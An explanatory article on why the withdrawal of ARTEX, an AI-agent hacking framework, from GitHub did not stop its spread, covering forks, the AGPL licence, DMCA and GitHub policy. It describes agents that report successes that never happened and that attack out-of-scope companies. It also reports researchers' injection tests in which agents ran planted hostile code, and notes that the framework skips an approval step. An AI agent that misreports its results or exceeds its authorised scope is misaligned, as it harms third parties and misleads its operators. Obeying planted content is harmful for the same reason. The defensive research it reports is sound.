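# Why removing ARTEX from GitHub did not stop its spread

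## What ARTEX is and how it left GitHub

ARTEX is an open-source program that connects a large language model to hacking tools and runs several AI agents against a computer network the operator chooses. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it on the code-hosting site GitHub in July 2026. The developer removed it on 8 October, one day after the security company CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used it against South Korean financial institutions. By 24 November, researchers had counted 7,596 exposed consoles (control panels of running copies that anyone on the internet could reach) that first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

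Programs like this have lawful uses, such as penetration tests, in which a system's owner agrees to an attack on it to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Testers have automated parts of that work for decades. ARTEX goes further because a language model decides what to try next, and it does so in the same way whether or not the owner agreed. Security people call such software dual-use because it helps both defenders and attackers.

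### How the program works

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, outlines how ARTEX arranges its agents. The operator enters a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. As they work, the program records the systems and weaknesses found, along with the state of the work, in a shared graph that links related items. The operator has fairly little to do after the start.

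The operator mostly watches ARTEX work. In *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, Poireault (2026) reported for Infosecurity Magazine that the developer wrote ARTEX in the programming language Go and built a web console into it. The console and the rest of the framework run on the operator's own server, so a victim's machine holds no copy of ARTEX to find. This is one reason researchers who want to measure its spread look for consoles.

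ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator has to connect one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and several Chinese models, including DeepSeek, which dominates in the attackers' installations that investigators have examined. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike compared the model to a car's engine, which would make ARTEX the body, frame and wheels. When ARTEX left GitHub in October, the models remained available, as did the scanning tools that frameworks of this kind rely on. Many of those tools are free and open source.

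Accounts of how well ARTEX works differ somewhat. The FBI warned that it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), for which researchers at the security company Check Point observed attackers' activity from inside the attackers' own consoles, also describes agents pursuing an objective with very little human involvement. But it found that the agents still fail and sometimes report successes that never happened, as Poireault noted. Meyers told ABC News that the agents have not come up with new types of vulnerability. They do what human attackers already did, faster and against more targets. On this evidence, ARTEX saves its operators labour and reduces the skill they need to some extent, which is enough reason for people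 to want a copy.

ARTEX is one of several agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs in which AI agents plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion. Others include CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI, Cairn and HexStrike AI. ABC News observed that the name ARTEX has come to stand for the whole class, so a loose mention in the press may not refer to this program. ARTEX is the newest of the frameworks that The Hacker News compared, and PentAGI and Cairn were already online before June 2026. Someone who wanted such a tool on 9 October and could not find ARTEX had others to choose from.

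### Copies, and two ways of removing them

A repository is a project's store of code and past changes on a hosting site such as GitHub. Anyone can read a public repository or clone it, which means downloading the files and their history to their own machine. A clone doesn't depend on the hosting site, so it keeps working if the original disappears.

On GitHub, a fork is a copy of a repository under another account. GitHub records where it came from, so outsiders can count forks, unlike clones on private disks. Programmers also use the word more loosely for a changed version that somebody else develops from the original, such as ScopeWeaver, a renamed ARTEX. A re-upload is a copy that someone posts as a new repository, or on another site, with no recorded link to the original, so anyone tracing copies through GitHub's list of forks would miss it.

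There are two ways for the code to come down. In a withdrawal, the author removes their own code. In a platform takedown, the hosting site removes it, either on its own initiative or after a legal notice. The two differ in which copies they can remove. An author can delete only the repository under their own account, while a hosting site can remove any copy on its servers, including copies the author doesn't know about. Neither can delete clones on other people's computers.

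### From July to 8 October 2026

Most accounts put the release in July. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, citing research by the internet-scanning company Censys, narrows it to late July. Greig (2026) gives August in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. July is the better date because the FBI, Cisco Talos and Poireault all give it.

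Autumn-27 also maintains ScopeSentry, a platform that discovers an organisation's internet-facing systems and scans them for vulnerabilities. According to TechRadar, Censys calls ScopeSentry a widely used Chinese platform and describes ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of that earlier work. This history probably helped ARTEX find an audience. The FBI estimates that within ten weeks the repository collected between 1,500 and 2,000 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users put on projects they like. Those ten weeks, from late July to the first days of October, cover nearly the whole time that the original was public. Stars are a poor measure of how many copies people took, because users can star a project without downloading it or clone it without starring it.

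According to the FBI, people were misusing ARTEX by August. The attacker in the South Korean case left folders on a server open to the public. Censys found that they had been open since mid-August, TechRadar reported, about seven weeks before anyone published an account of the campaign. The attacker had therefore obtained ARTEX within about a month of its release.

CrowdStrike publicly described the attack on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). It assessed with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and was after money. On 8 October the developer posted a statement about the misuse, and the repository went offline.

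The Hacker News writes that security vendors had already tied ARTEX to state-aligned intrusions when it was withdrawn from GitHub, but the dates in the other accounts do not fit this. According to Poireault, CrowdStrike's report came first, and Microsoft linked ARTEX to a state-aligned group later in October, after a compromise of customers of the IT company ConnectWise. Unless there was an earlier vendor report, the public case against ARTEX on the day of the withdrawal rested on a single, financially motivated campaign.

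This matters for judging the developer's speed. One day is a very quick response to a published report, and it is hard to see how an author waiting for public evidence could have acted much sooner. Most of the delay came before that, in the weeks between the first misuse and its discovery, while the code sat in the open for anyone to clone. (Whether Autumn-27 had heard of the misuse privately before 7 October is unknown.)

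### What the developer said

*'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, quotes from the statement, which appeared on Autumn-27's GitHub account. The developer, who writes in Chinese, acknowledges that malicious actors have used ARTEX in cyberattacks, denies any association with those attacks and calls such use "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer adds that ARTEX will become closed-source and receive no more updates. The FBI also records the developer's position that the tool was for authorised testing within defined scopes.

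The denial is plausible. CrowdStrike described its attacker as unknown, and Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise compromise to a group it tracks as Storm-0940. A record of building scanning tools for testers also fits the claim about intent, but that intent doesn't limit what other people can do with a copy of the program.

A closed-source developer keeps the code private and gives users, at most, a finished program or access to a service. Going closed source can restrict future versions of ARTEX, but it cannot make the code that people downloaded between July and October secret again. The accounts disagree on whether there will be future versions. TechRadar reports that the tool is going closed source with no further releases, while Сизов (2026), in *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті*, takes the move to mean that later releases will go only to paying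 customers. Both could be true if the promise to stop updating applied only to the public version.

A commercial version called ARTEX PRO exists, but it is weak evidence for the second reading because it may well belong to someone other than Autumn-27. The Hacker News lists it among the renamed forks, and Poireault also mentions it in connection with community forks.

### Who removed the code

The developer of ARTEX removed it from GitHub. The FBI, The Hacker News, Cox and Poireault all say so, and the FBI gives the date as 8 October. Some of the coverage could leave readers thinking that GitHub removed it, because The Hacker News uses "Was Taken Down" in its headline and TechRadar refers to the repository "being taken down" without saying who did it.

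These four observations are not independent, since Poireault links to a report by Google's threat intelligence group for the point and the FBI's notice draws on company research. Their agreement carries weight because the developer's own message announces an end to open development on the day the repository disappeared.

*I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026), a newsletter of 23 November, reports that several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub more than six weeks after the original repository disappeared. If GitHub had decided in October to clear ARTEX from the site, those copies would have been obvious targets. Their survival also suggests, but does not prove, that GitHub made no such decision, since a hosting site can remove one repository and leave its copies up.

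Whether GitHub played any part is less certain. The developer's message, as Cox reports it, mentions no request or legal notice from the company. GitHub could still have approached the developer privately before 8 October, and a statement from the company could settle the point. Even if GitHub did make such an approach, it was the developer who withdrew ARTEX. An author's withdrawal has limited reach, so the 8 October removal is poor evidence of what a takedown by GitHub would have done.

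### What a withdrawal could be expected to do

The Hacker News wrote that "pulling the code was supposed to slow it down," but reported that the opposite happened. It is unclear who expected the removal to have that effect. In the reported statement, the developer, Autumn-27, promises to stop publishing and updating ARTEX and disowns the attacks, but does not promise that they will become less frequent. If the purpose was to end the developer's own involvement, the withdrawal may have achieved it immediately.

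Removing ARTEX from GitHub could not take it away from people who already had clones. Someone who first heard of ARTEX on 9 October would have to find a copy somewhere other than the original address, and might give up or settle for an outdated or tampered version. Existing users would stop getting fixes and improvements from the original developer, so the tool could slowly decay unless others maintained it. These effects would be significant only if copies were hard to find and few people volunteered to maintain the tool.

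The timing makes any effect of the withdrawal hard to see. It came within a day of CrowdStrike's report, from which a large audience learned that ARTEX existed and worked. A rise in new consoles after 8 October could reflect that publicity or growth already under way, and it could have been steeper if the original repository had stayed up. There is no October to compare against in which the news broke and the code remained on GitHub, so it is unclear how many people the withdrawal delayed and how many it turned away.

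## What GitHub's rules and the licence let a removal reach

GitHub's published rules on forks, copyright complaints and dangerous code make it fairly easy to tell which copies the withdrawal could remove. ARTEX's licence resolves most of the remaining cases.

### What deletion removes

When an owner deletes a public repository, its page and the owner's copy of the code disappear, but the forks stay up. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility*, the oldest active public fork becomes the new upstream, or parent of all the others. That page covers the edition of GitHub that organisations run on their own servers. For the public site, GitHub's *Changing the visibility of a network* describes the same handover without mentioning the fork's age.

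The fork owners don't have to do anything, and some may not notice the change. They can still propose changes to each other's code, and those proposals now go to the new parent. Each fork holds the code from the last time its owner synchronised it with the original, so some surviving copies may be weeks behind the final version.

It is unclear from reports that the developer "removed" ARTEX whether Autumn-27 deleted the repository or made it private. The result is the same for everyone else, because GitHub also keeps public forks up, in a separate network, when their parent goes private. But a private repository would keep its code and history on GitHub for the developer, which would suit someone who plans to continue the project as closed source.

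A person who loses access to a private repository also loses any forks they made of it on GitHub, although clones on their own machine survive. GitHub can therefore extend a removal to forks, but it chooses not to for public code.

Deleting the original repository doesn't affect clones or re-uploads. If someone with a clone later tries to fetch updates, the request fails and their existing files stay as they were. GitHub treats a re-upload on its site as a separate repository, so it stays up.

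Public archives can also hold copies of a repository. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, collects public repositories from GitHub and other sites and keeps them after the originals are deleted, which is much of its purpose. An author who wants a copy removed from such an archive has to ask the archive. An archive may hold a copy of ARTEX if its crawler visited during the 74 days between publication on 26 July and the withdrawal.

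Cisco Talos judged that ARTEX's open-source release, and the forks and copies that stayed available, "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups of attackers.

### The licence ARTEX carried

Authors can often use copyright against copies they don't control. A programmer automatically owns the copyright in new code, and other people need permission to copy it. An open-source licence gives that permission to everyone in advance.

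Autumn-27 first distributed ARTEX under such a licence, AGPL-3.0, according to Lazzaroni's *ARTEX : tout savoir sur cette IA de cyberattaque* (2026), an article for a French cybersecurity news site. The article draws on Censys's research, *ARTEX: Agentic Asbestos* (2026), so the two are not independent sources. The licence file in an early fork would confirm the claim.

AGPL-3.0, version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License, is a copyleft licence that the Free Software Foundation published in 2007. Anyone may run, copy, change and distribute a program released under it, and may charge for doing so. People who distribute copies must supply the source code, keep the copyright notices and pass on the same freedoms. Anyone who modifies the program and lets other people use it over a network must also offer those users the modified source.

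Three of the licence's terms explain why Autumn-27 cannot recall the copies. The permissions last as long as the copyright and are "irrevocable provided the stated conditions are met". Everyone who receives a copy gets a licence directly from the original author, so someone who downloads a fork today has the same rights as someone who cloned the original in August. If a distributor breaks the conditions and loses its licence, the people who got copies from it keep their licences.

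The licence also doesn't restrict what people use the program for. Breaking into a bank with ARTEX is a serious crime, but it doesn't infringe the developer's copyright. The 8 October statement disowning the attacks could not change the licence terms for people who already had the code.

Autumn-27 can still make future versions closed-source, because copyright owners aren't bound by the licence they grant to others. This assumes that Autumn-27 wrote all of ARTEX. If outsiders contributed code under the AGPL, Autumn-27 would need their consent or have to remove their code before distributing a closed version.

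Some copyright claims against redistributors also remain possible. The AGPL allows them to rename ARTEX, as the makers of ScopeWeaver did, and to sell it. It does not allow them to remove the author's copyright notices or, unless they own the copyright, to sell a modified version while withholding its source code. It is unclear whether the sellers of ARTEX PRO comply. But a first-time violator who corrects the problem within 30 days of the copyright owner's notice gets the licence back. Enforcing the AGPL would therefore mostly lead to copies with proper notices and source code, which would not help the victims of an intrusion.

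If the reporting is wrong and ARTEX had no open-source licence, the developer could have sent takedown notices against re-uploads, copies on other sites and modified versions for sale. The existing forks might still have been protected, because GitHub's terms of service let users fork any public repository within the site.

### What a copyright notice can reach

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, protects hosting sites from liability for their users' copyright infringements if the sites follow a set procedure for complaints. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, the copyright owner, or someone acting with the owner's authority, sends a notice identifying the original work and the infringing copy. If the complaint covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it quickly. If it covers only certain files, the user first gets about one business day to change or delete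 them. GitHub checks that the notice is complete but leaves the two parties to settle whether the claim is valid.

Neither CrowdStrike, the FBI nor any of the South Korean financial institutions could have used the DMCA procedure against ARTEX, because they don't own its copyright. GitHub accepts DMCA notices only about copyright, not about whether a program is dangerous.

A DMCA notice can remove a repository's forks, whereas deleting the repository leaves them up. GitHub used to disable every fork whenever it disabled the parent. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, from 2014, announced that this would end because many forks differ significantly from their parents. Since then, a copyright owner has had to investigate the forks and list each one that infringes. GitHub separates any unlisted forks from the network and leaves them up.

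Two exceptions apply to projects that people are copying quickly. If the owner lists every fork that exists when they submit the notice, GitHub will also act against forks that appear before it processes the notice. If the network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may consider disabling all of it if the owner swears that a representative sample of the forks infringes.

A notice has to list each re-upload by its address, so the owner must find it first. For copies on other sites, the owner has to complain to each host separately. Hosts outside the United States may follow different law or ignore the complaint.

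The user can answer with a counter notice. GitHub then restores the code after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner shows they have gone to court. Since GitHub doesn't judge the merits, Autumn-27 could probably have taken many forks offline for a couple of weeks with notices that had no basis under the AGPL. But that would have been risky. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that senders swear to the facts under penalty of perjury and can owe damages for knowingly false claims. The guide also tells them to consider whether the user holds the code under an open-source licence, and in this case the AGPL would normally leave no grounds for a notice.

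A pseudonymous developer has another reason not to send a takedown notice, because it must include the sender's name, telephone number and physical address. GitHub removes personal details before publishing a notice, but it may give the full version to the people whose repositories it names. Autumn-27 would have risked revealing their real identity to strangers distributing a hacking tool, in a month when investigators were looking into attacks made with it.

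A redistributor who received repeated notices also would not necessarily lose their account. GitHub reviews each case before it blocks anyone, partly because open-source developers routinely fork popular projects that may later draw a complaint. Some other platforms suspend users automatically after three complaints.

Another approach in the guide is to contact the user and ask for removal. This is free and the licence doesn't prevent it, but the title of Cox's newsletter, "I'm not going to remove the repository", suggests that some redistributors refuse.

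### GitHub's rules on dual-use code

GitHub can remove code that breaks its rules, even without a copyright claim. Anyone can report a repository, and the company decides whether to remove it. Its current rules on hacking tools date back to a dispute in 2021.

In March of that year GitHub took down a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a vulnerability by using it. The code targeted flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, that attackers were already exploiting. TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform* recounts that many critics accused GitHub of acting on behalf of Microsoft, its parent company. GitHub responded that its policies already banned proof-of-concept code for vulnerabilities under active attack.

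The critics had a point even if Microsoft had no hand in the decision. Defenders use exploit code to check whether their systems are vulnerable and to build tools that detect attacks, and they need it most while attacks are under way. But working code also saves attackers time during the weeks when many organisations haven't yet installed the fix. A rule that depends on whether attacks are happening will always apply when both groups want the code.

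In April 2021, GitHub asked its users to comment on a draft policy. The draft, described in GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), barred "actively harmful content" from the site but welcomed "at-rest code" in support of security research. After a month of comments, the company adopted a revised text that explicitly permitted dual-use security research, according to GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). Vumetric's *GitHub Updates Policy to Remove Exploit Code When Used in Active Attacks* (2021) called the change a direct result of the criticism in March. Under the new wording, GitHub would leave an exploit up unless someone had built the code or its repository directly into an active campaign.

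GitHub's acceptable use policies ban content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns that are causing technical harm. Their examples are using the site to deliver malicious programs or to control infected machines. The ban applies to content that had no dual-use purpose, stated or implied, before the abuse began.

That last condition helps ARTEX a good deal, because Autumn-27 published it as a tool for authorised testing and later misuse doesn't bring the original under the ban. But someone who re-uploaded it after October and advertised it for break-ins would have trouble showing a dual-use purpose. Someone who posts the same files with a disclaimer and a contact address for abuse complaints is doing what GitHub recommends.

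GitHub's page on active malware and exploits makes a narrow exception for dual-use code abused on a very large scale. In rare cases, the company may restrict a specific copy to disrupt an ongoing attack that uses GitHub to deliver harmful code to the attackers' programs. It usually does so by requiring visitors to log in. When the rule was new, The Hacker News' *GitHub updates policy to remove exploit* (2021) noted that disabling or removing the copy is a "last resort" for cases where lesser restrictions are not feasible. Restrictions are temporary where possible, and owners can appeal.

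ARTEX fits this exception badly. An operator downloads the framework once, and the victim's machine never contacts GitHub to get it, so removing the repository during an intrusion would not interrupt the attack. GitHub could perhaps stretch the rule by arguing that a steady supply of copies to attackers amounts to direct support, and as a private company it has wide discretion in interpreting its own policies. But according to the page, restrictions are not meant to permanently purge dual-use content, or copies of it, from the site, and clearing every ARTEX fork from GitHub would be such a purge.

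The exception also suits an exploit for a single vulnerability better than an agentic offensive framework like ARTEX. Such an exploit loses much of its value as people install the fix, so requiring a login for a few weeks can give them useful time. No fix would make ARTEX obsolete in the same way, because it can work with whatever weaknesses it finds. A temporary restriction on it would therefore have no natural end date, and the rules offer little guidance on what to do in that case.

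So far GitHub has extended its reasoning to AI tools without narrowing it. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) argued that sharing code always has some educational value and that removing it takes away information researchers need. It proposed treating deepfake tools much as the company treats security research, by banning actively harmful projects and allowing dual-use ones. The proposal predates ARTEX by two years and concerns a different danger. The educational argument is harder to make for an agentic framework that does most of an attacker's work, since an operator can use it without learning much.

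The exception covers a "specific instance" of the content, so it doesn't automatically extend to forks. GitHub could probably disable a whole network of forks at once, since its software did so by default before 2014. It could also search its own site for re-uploads, which an outsider can do only in part. It can't remove copies hosted elsewhere, though its decision might prompt another site to act.

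### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates for ARTEX. Suppose a project has 100 forks, 1,000 clones on private machines and 5 re-uploads, 3 on GitHub and 2 on other sites. With the original, that makes 1,106 copies. Suppose also that nobody makes new copies during the removal.

| What happens | Original | Forks left | Re-uploads left | Clones left | Total left |
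|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner deletes the original | 0 | 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,105 |
| The owner deletes it and sends notices against every other copy on GitHub; no open-source licence, and all the claims are valid | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| The owner does the same, but the code is under the AGPL and everyone complies with it | 0 | 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,105 |
| GitHub puts the original behind a login | 1 | 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,106 |
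| GitHub removes every copy on its site, going beyond its present rules | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,002 |

The row for AGPL code shows the outcome after the fork owners have sent counter notices and the owner has declined to sue. The forks might be offline for a week or two before that.

In the second row, deleting the original first leaves exactly 100 repositories in the network, one too few for GitHub to consider a notice based on a sample. The owner then has to check and list all 100 forks and find the 3 re-uploads.

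Even the most thorough removal leaves about nine-tenths of the copies in existence, because most of them are clones. But a newcomer can't download a clone from a stranger's disk, and the removal cuts the number of public copies from 106 to 2, neither of them on the site where most people would look first. That could well be enough to make someone with a passing interest stop searching.

The gain is easily undone, though, because any of the 1,000 people with clones can post a new copy within minutes. The copyright owner then has to send another notice, or GitHub has to find the copy and remove it. If one clone holder in a hundred posted one copy, there would be 10 new public copies. If the owner's deletion were the only removal, 105 public copies would remain, and a newcomer would hardly need the clone holders.

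## Repository records and the people who redistribute ARTEX

An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub on 8 October, the day Autumn-27 withdrew the original. By 24 November the translation had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, according to The Hacker News. The FBI puts the original at 2,000 stars or fewer after about ten weeks in public, so the translation received at least nine times as many stars in under seven weeks.

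The translation, which made ARTEX easier to use for people who don't read Chinese, appeared on the day the developer gave up the tool. Whoever posted it already had a copy of the code. The timing doesn't prove much planning, since a language model can translate an interface within hours.

### When people forked it

On 20 November the translation gained a fork about every two minutes, or about 720 a day. It had been up for 47 days by the time of the count and had averaged about 147 forks a day, roughly a fifth of the 20 November rate.

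The forking was probably concentrated in late November. If the pace on 20 November held until the 24th, those four days account for about 2,900 forks, or some 40% of the total. But one day's rate can't establish this. If 20 November was an isolated spike, it contributed only about a tenth of the forks, and the rest could have arrived fairly evenly since October. GitHub records when each fork was made, so anyone with access to the list could check.

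There is a little more evidence for a late surge. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), of the cloud security company Wiz, wrote in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* on 23 November that ARTEX had "hundreds of forks". The next day, the translation alone had more than 6,900. They may have counted only versions that somebody had changed, or used a figure from earlier in the month, which would fit a surge.

The most likely cause is publicity. The FBI issued its notice on 13 November, and Amazon published its own study of ARTEX the same day, as Greig reported. Press coverage followed, and the fork rate of 20 November came a week after the notice. The FBI had warned that beginners could use ARTEX, and some readers probably took this as a recommendation.

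The forking rate on 20 November suggests that the November warnings, rather than the withdrawal, prompted the rush to copy ARTEX. If the withdrawal had backfired by making people grab copies while they still could, as is often suspected of removals, forking should have peaked in the days after 8 October. The total could still include an earlier, smaller rush.

### What forks and stars leave out

Neither forks nor stars prove that anyone ran ARTEX. Forking takes one click and copies the code from one GitHub account to another. To use the program, a person still has to download it, set it up on a server and connect a language model. Many people who fork a project never do this. Some want a spare copy in case the original disappears, and others are researchers or just curious. Automated accounts can also inflate the number of forks and stars.

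The counts can also miss users, since cloning doesn't increase either total. Forks of ScopeWeaver and other separately posted versions don't appear in the translation's count.

The English translation attracted most of the visible attention on GitHub, but The Hacker News reported that 80% of exposed consoles with a readable title had a Chinese interface and 19% an English one. The interface language doesn't reveal the operator's nationality. The number of forks, 6,900, doesn't measure working installations, and its similarity to the 7,596 consoles that appeared after the withdrawal is a coincidence.

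The "hundreds of copies" in the title of the TechRadar article are installations that Censys found running on the internet, not copies of the repository.

The fork count does show that the code will be hard to remove from GitHub. If the translator deleted the translation, several thousand forks would stay up.

### How the copies differ

According to the FBI notice quoted by Greig, ARTEX continues to spread through "community forks, localized variations, archived copies, and a commercial version". An archived copy preserves the program as it was at some point before the withdrawal, so it becomes more outdated over time. With a translation, people who couldn't comfortably use the program before can do so.

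Renamed versions, such as ScopeWeaver, are harder to find by searching for "ARTEX". Researchers have tested two others, AntiFox and ARTEX-ymh. A renamed version can still be fairly similar to the original. ScopeWeaver and ARTEX PRO (also written ARTEX-Pro) still use the original's favicon, the small icon shown in a browser tab.

ARTEX PRO is the commercial version. Paying customers expect support, which gives its sellers a reason to keep it working that volunteers don't have. A sale also creates a relationship between buyer and seller, which downloading a free fork doesn't require.

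At least one free fork also has an active maintainer. Egerland (2026) calls it the actively maintained successor to ARTEX in *ARTEX Now Ships a PHP2Shell Exploit Skill*, a post for the security company Netskope. The successor is independent of the developer and may or may not be the same repository as the English translation. Egerland also writes that Autumn-27 made the original repository private, which suggests that the developer did not delete it.

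On 21 October, 13 days after the withdrawal, the successor's maintainer added a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can use during a task. The skill covers PHP2Shell, a pair of vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. The PHP project released its fixes the same day. Five days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the vulnerabilities to its list of flaws under active attack. By 18 November, the maintainer had published four more releases, about one a week.

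Within two weeks of Autumn-27 withdrawing ARTEX, someone else was supplying updates. Copies of the successor therefore have a capability that the original lacked when Autumn-27 withdrew it. That capability may stay useful for a long time, because about 27 million PHP services were still vulnerable on 18 November, and some 22.8 million of those run versions that will never get a fix.

Egerland also reports that Netskope saw downloads of ARTEX with the new skill in its customers' environments, and takes this as a sign that attackers are using it. That inference is weak because ARTEX runs on the operator's server, so a download inside a company's network could just as well come from its own security staff trying it out.

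The software security company ReversingLabs made a larger comparison of copies, analysing 184 operator builds (versions that people had prepared for use) from 11 forks. According to a summary in The Hacker News, the agents kept changing how they identified themselves and replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes. A list of known addresses therefore goes out of date quickly, whichever fork an attacker has chosen. The average of about 17 builds per fork also shows that a single fork can supply many operators, so the number of forks can also understate the number of users.

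### The risk to people who run a copy

Anyone who downloads ARTEX from a stranger has to trust that the stranger hasn't added anything. Git, the software that tracks changes in a repository, offers a partial check. It gives each saved state of a project an identifier computed from the files and their history, so a copy with the same identifier as the original's last state contains the same code. But a newcomer in November would have had to learn the right identifier from someone reliable. The check also doesn't work for a translation or a maintained fork, because those are meant to differ from the original.

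Container images make checking even harder. A container image bundles a program with the other software it needs, so users can start it without assembling the parts themselves. Someone who builds an image can include code that isn't in the published repository, and most users would never notice. The least skilled users gain the most from a ready-made image and are also the least able to inspect one.

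Even an unmodified copy can be dangerous to its operator. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which two security companies, NebuSec and Baldur Security, got ARTEX to run code they had planted on the systems it was scanning. The code ran inside the container that holds the operator's passwords and keys. Neither company showed a way from the container into the rest of the server.

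NebuSec, based in San Francisco, built decoy web services and pointed unmodified copies of ARTEX at them. With the first six decoys and two language models, the planted code ran in 33 of 36 attempts, once after 27 seconds. A seventh decoy, added later, worked in all eight attempts. The agents followed none of the eight direct instructions NebuSec planted, but they ran hostile code when it was part of something that looked like ordinary work.

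NebuSec chose the decoys and gave the two models different tasks, so its 33 out of 36 result does not estimate how often this would succeed against real attackers. Denmark's Baldur Security offers weaker evidence because it documented only a single run with one model. But a third group, Café Security Research, reached a similar conclusion from the source code alone, finding that ARTEX skips its engine's built-in approval step for every agent. Three groups using different methods are unlikely to have found the same weakness by accident.

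McCarthy and Ramati write that ARTEX shipped with its console open to the internet by default, often with the default login details, and that many operators never change these settings. An honest tester's console may contain details of a client's unfixed weaknesses.

Withdrawing ARTEX from GitHub made these faults harder to fix, and they put the passwords of legitimate users at risk as well as those of criminals. Each fork keeps the faults until its own maintainer repairs them, and a repair in one fork doesn't automatically reach the others.

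### "Already copied everywhere"

Cox interviewed several people who distribute ARTEX about why they do it and what they thought of requests to take it down. Both the newsletter's headline and that of the accompanying article are quotations. The first is a refusal, and the second, "The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere", reads like an answer to those requests. Whoever said it, this argument is the one most worth testing, because it would justify almost any distributor continuing.

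Its factual premise is largely true. Thousands of forks exist, along with renamed versions and an unknown number of clones. No distributor can recall them all, and a skilled group that already has a clone would lose nothing if every public copy disappeared.

The conclusion that removal is pointless also assumes that losing one public copy makes no difference to who ends up using ARTEX. The number of copies can't establish this, because people don't choose among them at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 newcomers look for ARTEX in a week, that 800 of them go to the best-known repository, and that one in ten of those 800 would give up if it were gone. Removing that repository would stop 80 people, while removing an obscure fork that only two people find would stop two at most, even though the code would still be widely available in both cases.

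The best-known copy also saves newcomers from judging which copy to trust. Nearly 18,500 stars are reassuring, though they don't show that a program is safe, and a new user is likely to prefer a popular repository to a fork with no stars from an unknown account. If the popular one vanished, people could still find a fork, but it would have a much smaller following, and its users would have less reason to believe that nobody had added a backdoor.

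Such obstacles are most likely to stop people with little experience. Their access to ARTEX also worries the FBI most, judging by its emphasis on minimal expertise. A state-aligned group has staff who can find a copy, read the code and maintain their own version.

The argument applies particularly badly to a maintained fork. A distributor who reposts the October code adds little to what is already available, but the successor's maintainer publishes new capabilities that were not already widely available. If the maintainer stopped, existing releases would remain in circulation, but there might be no new ones.

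The argument is also somewhat circular. The translation had no forks on 8 October. It has thousands now because one person posted it and others copied it, and each of them can point to the rest as proof that their own copy doesn't matter. Each may be right about their own copy even if the copies together do matter.

Still, the argument has some force for one distributor acting alone. If the owner of an ordinary fork deletes it, a visitor will probably find another within minutes. Even if every distributor stopped at once, an unknown number of people would switch to another framework. Cisco Talos's judgement that the surviving copies helped attackers adopt ARTEX is evidence that those copies matter, but it doesn't measure how much.

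Distributors may have other motives that are harder to defend. A popular repository brings its owner attention, and ARTEX PRO presumably brings its sellers money. Neither motive depends on whether the code is already available elsewhere.

### What defenders get from the copies

A better argument for leaving the copies up is that defenders need them. Researchers at Tracebit, a company that sells digital decoys, wanted to know how ARTEX behaves inside a company's cloud account. The original repository was gone by then, so they used the fork AntiFox. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that the agents reached a confirmed objective in 58 of 60 runs in an undefended replica of such an account. After the researchers planted nine traps, the agents succeeded in 11 of 59 runs.

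All 59 of those runs also set off a canary, a decoy that alerts the defenders when someone touches it. With five of the six language models tested, the median time to the first alert was under five minutes. Tracebit built the environment and sells this kind of defence, so other companies should expect weaker results. But the researchers needed a working copy of ARTEX to run the test, as did NebuSec for its experiments and Café Security Research for its reading of the source code.

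Supporters of restricting access usually reply that researchers can share dangerous software among themselves, as they have long done with malware samples. One laboratory copy is enough for a study whose results everyone can read, but an attacker needs a working copy. Restricting access would therefore hinder attackers more than defenders, at least if the researchers who need ARTEX could get it.

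Private sharing favours large companies with established contacts, while a small group or a student might have to wait or be refused. Someone would also have to decide who qualifies, and ARTEX's pseudonymous author has shown no sign of wanting to do that. A public copy is simpler for research and probably faster.

Defenders also want tools for routine penetration tests, but the case for ARTEX is weaker there. A tester has permission to attack only certain systems, known as the scope. Joensen (2026) warns in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, an account of Baldur Security's test, that a client's outdated internet record may now lead to another company's system. A program told to test everything under the client's name could then attack a company that never agreed to be tested. In Baldur's testing, the agents quickly turned their attention to companies that resembled the target but were out of scope.

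Café Security Research's review found that ARTEX applies its scope limits to its own records but not to the commands its agents run, The Hacker News reported. A careful tester could restrict the program from outside, and because the code is open, somebody could also fix the fault in a fork. Until then, a tester who uses ARTEX without such restrictions risks breaking into a stranger's network while working for a client.

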